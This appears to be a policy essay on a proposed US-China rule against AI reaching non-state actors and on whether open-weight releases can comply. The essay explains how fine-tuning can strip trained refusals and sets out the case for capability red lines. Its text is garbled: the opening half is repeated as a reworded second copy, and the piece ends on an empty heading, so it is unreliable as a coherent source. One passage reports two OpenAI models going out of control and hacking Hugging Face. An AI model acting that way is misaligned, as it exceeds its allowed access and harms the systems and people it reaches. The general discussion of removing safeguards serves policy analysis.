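# Open-weight AI and a US-China rule against proliferation to non-state actors

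## The proposed rule and what an open-weight release does

On 14 May 2026, while the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would work on best practices for artificial intelligence. The aim, as quoted by Semafor, was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act under a state's lawful authority. Officials who use the phrase about AI usually mean criminals and terrorists, but it also covers companies and private citizens. No text of such a rule has surfaced since, and the proposal remains a general idea that the United States and China should each prevent powerful AI capabilities from reaching non-state actors.

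Developers in both countries publish strong models as open-weight releases, which means they post the trained model online for anyone to download, run and change. Both governments encourage this. Because criminals can download the models too, the practice may be incompatible with the rule. That depends on what the rule would forbid, which nobody has settled, and on what people can do with a model once they have it.

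### The diplomacy from May to November 2026

The worry in May centred on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It had exposed major security vulnerabilities in software, and banks were making urgent repairs. David Lawder of Reuters reported on 14 May that government officials feared criminal or terrorist groups would exploit Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. Lawder described the planned protocol a little differently from Bessent, saying it was to keep "non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models". Keeping bad actors from exploiting a model is a different goal from keeping it out of their hands, and it matters a good deal which one the two governments meant.

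China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The ministry gave no details of its scope, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent described talks "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety. So the non-proliferation framing came from the American side. The two governments had last formally discussed AI risks in May 2024, before they reached an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

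Two months later both governments signed a statement that points in another direction. On 23 July, in Chengdu, the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) backed open-source AI models built with "strong security assurance". Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called it the first APEC statement on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source. In The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), the industry analyst Wei Sun reads the phrase about assurance as a way for hesitant governments to accept open models while still testing and verifying them. Nothing in the reported passages concerns who may receive the models. (Officials tend to say "open source" where engineers would say "open weight". In the stricter usage an open-source model also comes with its training code and information about its data,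 but a person needs only the weights to run a model and alter it.)

The United States and China held their first formal exchange on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). President Xi Jinping was then in Washington on a state visit, which produced two commitments on AI: a dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. Otherwise the American and Chinese wordings, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both give the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and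 neither passage mentions non-state actors or open weights. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

The closest thing to the proposed rule in September was Xi's statement to Trump, in China's account of the talks, that the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). That statement concerns how AI is used and leaves open who may have which systems.

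In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those items, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what counted as an incident, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out a week later. Of these items, testing before release matters most for open weights, because a bad test result can't change anything once an open model is released.

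Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondary source, reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not gone into what "minimal" meant. The next day, Bessent described a more definite understanding in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Neither Trump nor Bessent reported a protocol on non-state actors or any result concerning open weights.

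It is not known whether the AI exchange due in November took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. A week later, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the exchange as set for that month, and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. No report of a meeting had appeared by early December, though the governments may count their conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

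### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very long calculation that predicts the next piece of a text. The computer converts the text to numbers and combines them with numbers stored in the model, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on enormous amounts of text, measure how wrong each prediction was, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's abilities come from these weights rather than from handwritten rules, so anyone who has the weights and a computer large enough to run them has the abilities too.

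Training a leading model takes a data centre, but the trained model is a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

With a closed model, the developer keeps those files. Users send requests to the developer's computers and receive only the answers, so the developer can monitor how people use the model and decide who gets access. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report that Semafor cites. The developer of an open-weight model, the kind that the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes, cannot refuse access in this way because users don't need its permission.

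Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are trained into the weights. Late in training, developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Other safeguards are part of the service built around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, identity checks, and staff who look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine gets the trained refusals but can leave out the other safeguards.

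The trained refusals can also be changed by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It works the same way as the original training (measure the error, adjust the weights) but uses perhaps a few thousand examples instead of a large part of the internet, so it costs far less. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Somebody else might fine-tune the same model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, which can undo the refusals, or on specialist literature, which can add an ability that the developer had left out. Companies that sell access to closed models sometimes offer fine-tuning too, but they can inspect the examples and turn a customer away. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the degree to which it still works after someone with the weights has tried to remove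 it.

Publication is permanent because a download is a complete copy that works without any connection to the developer. The developer can take down the original page and hosting sites can delete their copies, but neither can delete the copies on private drives or stop people from sharing them. A licence can prohibit harmful uses, and a court might enforce it against a company with a known address, but an anonymous criminal has little to fear from it. If someone finds a flaw after release, the developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version, and people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

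A test on the day of release may understate what an open-weight model will eventually be able to do, because people keep improving fine-tuning methods and connecting old models to new software tools. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can respond to such discoveries by tightening access, but a government that has approved an open release can only restrict future releases.

An open release also leaves governments unable to vet who receives the model. They can vet the buyer when a company exports a sensitive machine, but a developer that publishes weights controls only when they are released, not who downloads them. In effect, it transfers the model at once to every non-state actor with an internet connection, in both countries and everywhere else. Some of them may not be able to run it, since the largest models need several expensive processors. But people can rent them by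 the hour, so the hardware is less of a barrier to an organised group with some money than to a lone amateur.

### Three readings of the rule

The statements of 2026 leave room for at least three different rules, and an open-weight release fares differently under each.

On the strict reading of Bessent's phrase, non-state actors may not obtain powerful models at all. Publishing a powerful model's weights would necessarily break such a rule, because anyone could download them, including those the rule excludes. Better safeguards or evidence that the model does little harm would not change this, because the rule concerns possession. The only flexibility is in the word "powerful". If the governments fixed a level of ability, developers could keep publishing models below it but could never publish models above it. If they meant the strongest models of the day, developers could publish each model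 once newer ones had overtaken it, so the rule would only delay publication.

The strict reading, though, forbids far more than anyone intends. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek are all non-state actors, as are the private businesses that pay for access to closed models. A rule that kept powerful models from all non-state actors would forbid AI companies to hold their own models. Bessent plainly did not intend this, since he called the three American companies "very good partners" in the interview that Lawder reported. Any workable version needs exceptions. A government could, for instance, license a company and so bring its work under the state's lawful authority, which is the test in the UN Security Council's 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. Licensing would work for closed models, whose developers can pass the conditions of a licence on to their customers, but not for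 open weights, because a developer who does not know who has downloaded a model cannot hold them to any conditions.

On the capability reading, the rule forbids non-state actors from obtaining specified dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with pathogens. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University described the concern in roughly these terms on 12 May, two days before Bessent spoke. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that she counted the spread of attack capabilities in cybersecurity and biosecurity to non-state actors among the most pressing risks. Whether an open release breaks this version of the rule depends on the model. A model with too little knowledge of biology to help anyone is harmless in this respect, whoever holds it. The difficult case is a model that has the knowledge but refuses to use it. If a downloader can remove the refusal with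 an afternoon's fine-tuning, the developer has handed over the capability, even if the original model always refused. Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out by removing certain texts before training, and the question then is how easily someone could put it back.

If the two governments adopted this reading, they would have to agree on a capability threshold, meaning a tested level of dangerous ability above which different release rules apply. They would also have to test each model after removing its refusals as thoroughly as a capable attacker could, because they would learn very little from testing it with the refusals intact.

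Under the misuse reading, the rule would require states to stop non-state actors from causing serious harm with AI, whatever models those actors hold. States would have to do less when a model is released and more afterwards. Xi's line about "misuse and abuse" and Lawder's wording ("bad actors", "exploiting") fit this reading best. A government could comply while publishing any model, or letting others publish it, if it made harm hard to carry out in other ways, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software before attackers reach it, and prosecuting offenders. The US Treasury was already doing something similar in May, when it worked with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities.

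Open release is compatible with the misuse reading only if those defences hold, and no government can be sure in advance that they will. If they fail, the state that promised to prevent the harm cannot withdraw the weights and can control only the next release. It would then probably start assessing what the next model can do before anyone publishes it, as it would under the capability reading. I expect the two readings to differ less in practice than on paper, and a treaty drafter could well combine them.

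## The proposed rule and what an open-weight release does

On 14 May 2026, while the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would work on best practices for artificial intelligence. Semafor quoted him as saying the aim was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act under a state's lawful authority. Officials who use the phrase about AI usually mean criminals and terrorists, but it also covers companies and private citizens. No text of such a rule has surfaced since, only the idea that the United States and China should each prevent powerful AI capabilities from reaching non-state actors.

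Developers in both countries publish strong models as open-weight releases, and both governments encourage the practice. The developers post the trained model online, where anyone, including a criminal, can download it, run it and change it. Open-weight releases therefore seem incompatible with the rule. Whether they are depends on what the rule would forbid, which nobody has settled, and on what people can do with a model once they have it.

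### The diplomacy from May to November 2026

The worry in May centred on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. It had exposed major security vulnerabilities in software, and banks were making urgent repairs. David Lawder of Reuters reported on 14 May that government officials feared criminal or terrorist groups would exploit Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system. Lawder wrote that the planned protocol was to keep "non-state bad actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models", which differs a little from Bessent's description. Keeping a model out of someone's hands is a different goal from keeping a bad actor from exploiting it, and it matters a good deal which one the two governments meant.

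China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the ministry gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent described it as talks "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a broader "race to the top" on safety. So the non-proliferation framing came from the American side. The two governments had last formally discussed AI risks in May 2024, before they reached an understanding on human control of nuclear weapons.

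Two months later both governments signed a statement that points in another direction. On 23 July, in Chengdu, the 21 economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) backed open-source AI models built with "strong security assurance". Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called it the first APEC statement on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source. In The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026), the industry analyst Wei Sun reads the phrase about assurance as a way for hesitant governments to accept open models while still testing and verifying them. Nothing in the reported passages concerns who may receive the models. (Officials tend to say "open source" where engineers would say "open weight". In the stricter usage an open-source model also comes with its training code and information about its data,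 but a person needs only the weights to run a model and alter it.)

China and the US held their first formal exchange on AI during trade negotiations, in the eighth round of their economic consultations. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping was then in Washington on a state visit, which produced two commitments on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists these as a dialogue, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology. Otherwise the American and Chinese wordings, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both give the purpose as exchanging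 views on risks and benefits, and neither passage mentions non-state actors or open weights. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

In September, the closest thing to the proposed rule was a line in China's account of the talks. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That promise covers how AI is used but doesn't specify who may have which AI systems.

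Bessent set out American expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. He wanted the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those items, and neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what counted as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Of these items, testing before release is the most relevant to open weights, because a bad test result can't change anything once an open model is released.

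Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not gone into what "minimal" meant, according to a secondary source, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent described an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. The leaders and Bessent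 do not mention open weights or a protocol on non-state actors in any of these accounts.

It is not known whether the AI exchange due in November took place. The governments had announced no separate date for it by 17 November. A week later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The article still described the exchange as due that month. No report of a meeting had appeared by early December, though the governments may count their conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

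### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very long calculation that predicts the next piece of text. The computer converts the text it is given into numbers and combines them with the model's stored numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on enormous amounts of text, measure how wrong each prediction was, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's abilities come from this training rather than from hand-written instructions. They are stored in the weights, so anyone who has the weights and a computer large enough to run them has the abilities.

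Training a leading model requires a data centre, but the product is a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

With a closed model, the developer keeps those files. Users send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return only the answers. The developer can therefore monitor how people use the model and choose who gets access. Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. The developer of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, cannot refuse users in this way because they don't need its permission to run the model.

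Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are trained into the weights. Late in training, developers reward the model for refusing, for example, to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, identity checks, and staff who look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine gets the trained refusals but can leave out the service's safeguards.

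Anyone with the weights can also change the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The method is the same as in the original training (measure the error, adjust the weights), but it uses perhaps a few thousand examples instead of a large part of the internet, so it costs far less. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the same style. Somebody else might fine-tune the same model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, which can undo the refusals, or on specialist literature, which can add an ability that the developer left out. Companies that sell access to closed models sometimes offer fine-tuning too, but they can inspect the examples and turn a customer away. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the degree to which it still works after someone with the weights has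 tried to remove it.

Publication is permanent because a download is a complete copy that works without any connection to the developer. The developer and hosting sites can remove the copies they host, but they cannot delete files on private drives or stop people from passing them on. A licence can prohibit harmful uses, and a court might hold a company with a known address to its terms, but it does little to deter an anonymous criminal. If somebody finds a flaw after launch, the developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, while the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version. People who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old version.

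A test on the day an open-weight model is released may understate what the model will eventually be able to do, because people keep improving fine-tuning methods and connecting old models to new software tools. The developer of a closed model can respond to such advances by restricting access, but a government that approved an open release can only restrict later releases.

An open release also has no list of recipients for a government to vet, as it could vet the buyer of an exported sensitive machine. The developer controls only when the weights are published. Publishing them in effect transfers the model to every non-state actor with an internet connection, in the US, China and everywhere else, at once. Having the weights does not guarantee being able to use them, since the largest models need several expensive processors to run. But people can rent such processors by the hour, so the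 hardware is less of a barrier to an organised group with some money than to a lone amateur.

### Three readings of the rule

The statements of 2026 leave room for at least three different rules, and an open-weight release fares differently under each.

On a strict reading of Bessent's phrase, non-state actors may not obtain powerful models at all. Publishing a powerful model's weights would necessarily break such a rule, because anyone could download them, including non-state actors. Better safeguards or evidence that the model does little harm would not change this, because the rule concerns possession. Whether a model could be published would depend only on how the governments defined "powerful". If they fixed a level of ability, developers could keep publishing models below it but could never publish those above it. If they meant the strongest models of the day, developers could publish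 each model once newer ones had overtaken it, so the rule would only delay publication.

Taken literally, though, the strict reading forbids far more than anyone intends, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and the private businesses that pay for access to closed models are all non-state actors. It would forbid AI companies to hold their own products. Bessent plainly did not mean that, since he called the three American companies "very good partners" in the interview that Lawder reported. Any workable version needs exceptions. A government could, for instance, license a company and so bring its work under the state's lawful authority, which is the test in the UN Security Council's 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. That would fix the rule for closed models, whose developers can pass the conditions of a licence on to their customers, but not for open weights, because a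 developer who does not know who has downloaded a model cannot hold those users to any conditions.

On the capability reading, the rule forbids non-state actors from obtaining specified dangerous capabilities, such as expert help with pathogens. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University described the concern in roughly these terms on 12 May, two days before Bessent spoke. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that she counted the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors in cybersecurity and biosecurity among the most pressing risks. Whether an open release breaks this rule depends on the model. A model with too little knowledge of biology to help anyone is harmless in this respect, whoever holds it. The difficult case is a model that has the knowledge but refuses to use it. If a downloader can remove the refusal with an afternoon's fine-tuning, the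 developer has handed over the capability, even if the model refused when it was released. Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out by removing certain texts before training, and the issue is then how easily someone could put it back.

Two governments that adopted this reading would have to agree on a capability threshold, meaning a tested level of dangerous ability above which different release rules apply. They would also have to test each model as an attacker would use it, after doing their best to remove its refusals, because a test with the refusals intact would reveal very little about what an attacker could do.

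Under the misuse reading, states would have less to do when a model is released and more to do afterwards. They would have to stop non-state actors from causing serious harm with AI, whatever models those actors hold. Xi's line about "misuse and abuse" fits this reading best, as does Lawder's use of "bad actors" and "exploiting". A government could comply while letting developers publish any model they liked, as long as it made harm hard to carry out, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software before attackers reach it, and prosecuting offenders. The US Treasury was already doing something similar in May, when it worked with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their vulnerabilities.

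Open release is compatible with the misuse reading only if those defences hold, and no government can be sure of that in advance. If they fail, the state that promised to prevent the harm cannot withdraw the weights and can control only the next release. It would then probably start asking what the next model can do before anybody publishes it, which amounts to applying the capability reading. The two readings are therefore likely to differ less in practice than they do on paper.

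### Marginal uplift

Both of them also depend on how much a model adds to what people can already do. Marginal uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a model gives someone beyond what other available tools already give. For a particular person and a particular task it is a subtraction:

marginal uplift = (chance of success with existing tools plus the model) − (chance of success with existing tools)

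In an invented example, a novice who attempts a certain attack with search engines, textbooks and older models succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Adding a newly published model raises this to 5 per cent, a marginal uplift of 3 percentage points. If 200 such novices try in a year, the expected number of successes rises from 4 to 10. An expert who would have succeeded 60 per cent of the time without the new model might gain one percentage point from it, or nothing, so an uplift figure means little unless we know which users it describes.

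The choice of baseline matters just as much. Compared with having no tools at all, where the novice's chance might be 0.5 per cent, the new model appears to add 4.5 points, which overstates its effect. If another developer has already published a similar model that raises the novice's chance to 4.8 per cent, the new release adds only 0.2 points, and its developer can fairly argue that withholding it would protect almost nobody.

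If developers make that argument in turn, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. For example, three releases a few months apart might raise the novice's chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent, then to 4, then to 5. Each adds only one point, but together they more than double the chance. A rule with a limit of 2.5 points would allow all three if it compared each model with whatever was already public, but would block the third if it compared each model with the tools available before the first release.

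## The case that the most capable weights must stay closed

A fixed ceiling would stop small increases from adding up in this way. No developer could publish weights above a stated level of ability, even if similar models were already public. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed such a ceiling more than a year before Bessent spoke. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

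Most of their paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the danger that great powers will fight over it. The proposal about weights is part of their discussion of terrorism and doesn't depend on anyone ever building a superintelligence.

### Deterring intent and denying capability

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain one another by threats. A state close to building superintelligence would alarm its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or could lose control of it. The rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run or attacking the data centre's power supply, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.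 It gives a government that foresees sabotage a reason not to attempt superintelligence, but does not remove its ability to try.

Threats work only on people who can be found and have something to lose. Satellites can detect a large data centre, and governments generally want their countries to survive. A small group running a downloaded model on rented processors may go undetected until it attacks, and AI may make the attack harder to trace. Some groups also don't care whether they survive. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks used "rogue actors" as shorthand for terrorists and others who are imprudent, irrational or indifferent to self-preservation. Because states can't rely on dissuading such people, they have to limit their capabilities.

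The risk of an attack rises with the number of people who hold the weights. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each holder of a model that can help make weapons has a one-in-a-thousand chance of using it for an attack in a given year. With one holder, the yearly risk of an attack is 0.1 per cent. With a thousand independent holders, it is about 63 per cent, and persuading half of them not to attack would only reduce it to about 39 per cent.

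### Three levers

To deny rogue actors dangerous AI, Hendrycks and colleagues propose three levers, all modelled on existing controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a licence that names each chip's recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. The chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down if somebody smuggled them across a border.

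Information security protects the weights, and the research behind them, from theft and leaks. Companies would restrict each employee's access, vet new staff and watch for employees who might steal or leak the weights, including those who might publish them out of conviction. The authors want defences good enough to stop such insiders and well-funded terrorist groups, but not the best foreign intelligence services. They think stopping those services would take years and drive away much of the workforce, since Chinese nationals make up at least 10% of researchers at most American AI companies.

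AI security means safeguards for closed models that the public can use, with government testing to check that the safeguards work. A virologist with a legitimate project could pass an identity check and use abilities that the company denies to anonymous customers. This is meant to answer the complaint that closing a model wastes its scientific value, though it helps only researchers a company approves.

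Publishing the weights defeats information security completely, because nobody needs to steal them. It also removes every AI security measure except the trained refusals. The need for chips remains, but it is a poor barrier when some open-weight models already run on a personal device (Hedlin 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

### Why release could be worse than theft

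Hendrycks and colleagues judge that public release of weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than theft by a rival. They would therefore tolerate some risk that China will steal a model while forbidding its American developer to publish it. A rival superpower that steals the weights is only one more holder, and it can be deterred. It also has little use for a biological weapon, which is hard to control and might spread to its own population. Hendrycks told Frazier that biological capability is "less interesting" to a superpower for this reason. Publication gives the same weights to terrorists, who are far more likely to make such a weapon.

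The other half of their argument is that publication is permanent. They compare the weights to a bioweapon "cookbook", which is "irreversibly proliferated" once somebody publishes it. While the danger is uncertain, this favours waiting, because a developer can still publish a withheld model if the fears turn out to be exaggerated but can't take back a published one if they turn out to be right.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that argues against treating "open" and "closed" as the only choices, also accepts that releasing weights is permanent. But permanence alone doesn't justify keeping them closed, since a textbook is just as hard to withdraw. It matters only if the released model is very dangerous.

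Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international red line that follows the capability reading. Governments would agree to ban outright the release of models above certain capability thresholds, such as a model equal to an expert virologist. The precedent they cite is the Biological Weapons Convention, which rival states accepted because they shared an interest in keeping such weapons from spreading. The paper's conclusion extends the restriction to open-weight models with advanced cyberattack capabilities. For models below the line, they want developers to weigh risks and benefits, and they grant that open releases have clear benefits, including for safety research.

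The red line is vaguer than it sounds. In early 2025, some leading systems without bioweapons safeguards were reported to already beat experts on numerous virology tests. Open models have consistently trailed closed ones by a few months, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China's *The AI issue America and China can cooperate on now* (2026). If the red line means test scores, some public weights have probably crossed it already, and a ban would come too late for those. If it means the ability to guide a novice through the laboratory work, governments would need a much more demanding test.

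### What its supporters have said since

Wang has since faced this problem at Meta. The company had long published the weights of its Llama models, but it kept those of Muse Spark private when it released the model in April 2026. According to a secondary account, Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, Wang told Bloomberg that early training had triggered high-risk areas, "particularly around bio risk", and that other laboratories were having the same difficulty. Meta also had a commercial reason, since its rivals had been earning more by selling access to closed models, as Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) points out.

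In September, Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided whether to publish those of the more capable version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Deciding model by model is consistent with the red line, but nothing obliges Meta to decide the same way next time.

Schmidt has also worried that the West has too few open models. He said at Davos in January 2026 that American companies were largely moving to closed models while China's approach stayed largely open, and that Europe would end up using Chinese models unless it spent heavily on its own. Slashdot's *Europe Must Invest in Open Source AI or Cede To China* (2026) quotes him. His remarks are consistent with the red line, because Europe could publish models below it. But any agreement between the US and China wouldn't cover a European developer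 that reached the frontier.

Former officials have mostly asked for less than a ban. Those in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) want talks because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Neither side would have to accept a limit to provide that insight. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, comes closer to proposing real constraints, building on remarks by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, at an unofficial US-China dialogue. Chan wants both countries to adopt common restrictions on what models will help with in cyber, chemical and biological matters, so that attackers can't simply choose the laxer country's models. This could work with closed models, but users can remove the restrictions from open-weight ones. Extending Chan's guidelines to open-weight models would therefore require either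 safeguards that survive release or a limit on release itself.

Loke and Casper would start with a gentler step, a technical working group that might later lead to red lines for both open and closed models. They see open weights as a promising subject for talks between rivals because researchers anywhere can inspect them without trusting the developer. Such inspection would make a breach of a red line easy to discover, but only after the weights had been released.

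### What the argument depends on

The red line protects people only if a lack of expertise now stops attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. They argue that a similar group could do far more harm if AI guided it in designing pathogens, sourcing materials and dispersing the result. They also think that defenders would not keep up, because a pathogen would keep replicating while scientists looked for a treatment.

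But someone who gets advice from a model still needs a laboratory. Qi Haotian, who replies to Chan in the same collection, thinks AI design tools are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and materials can be obtained across borders. If access to laboratories and materials is the main obstacle, governments could get more protection from supervising laboratories and suppliers than from closing weights. This argument becomes weaker as models can explain more of the practical work.

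The case for the red line is weaker in cybersecurity than in virology, because it is less certain that attackers have the advantage. Its proponents point to power grids, water systems and other infrastructure that operators can't easily take offline to repair, but concede that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser holds up better. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes a case that points the other way. In July 2026 two OpenAI models went out of control and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, and a Chinese open model offered a defensive solution. One incident doesn't settle which side has the advantage, but it shows that keeping a model from attackers can also mean keeping it from defenders.

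A ban also makes sense only if safeguards fail once the weights are public. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* judges that users can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model. If developers found a way to make a dangerous ability very hard to restore, there would be much less reason to ban publishing such models. A red line that followed the capability reading would already allow for this, because testers would try to undo a model's safeguards before testing it.

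The remaining condition, that both powers comply, looks the hardest to meet. Hendrycks told Frazier that competitive pressure mostly determines how companies behave, so he puts little faith in voluntary restraint. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* provides some evidence for this. It describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba followed another developer's open release within weeks, with models of similar ability and no comparable evaluations. A ban in one country would have the same weakness. Hedlin writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. On those figures, American restraint alone would delay attackers by a few months.

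Hendrycks and colleagues think China would comply out of self-interest. The United States helped secure Russia's loose nuclear and chemical material after the Soviet collapse because that material threatened everyone, and they think terrorists with bioweapons would too. Frazier asked whether Beijing might let militants in the Middle East have advanced AI to draw America into a war there. Hendrycks answered that Beijing would have no such incentive to share biological capabilities, and would struggle to pass on some advanced capabilities without others.

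The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump should approach AI talks with China* argues that an effective safety agreement is unattainable while China believes it can catch up and doesn't fear reprisal for breaking the terms. That objection is strongest against limits on developing AI. A ban on publishing weights would be less restrictive, because both countries could still build whatever they liked. China would still have to give something up, because its policymakers use open weights to modernise industry and to weaken the effect of American chip controls, as Loke and Casper explain. Somebody would also have to run the tests, and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body clearly empowered to do so.

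### A virology line for general-purpose models

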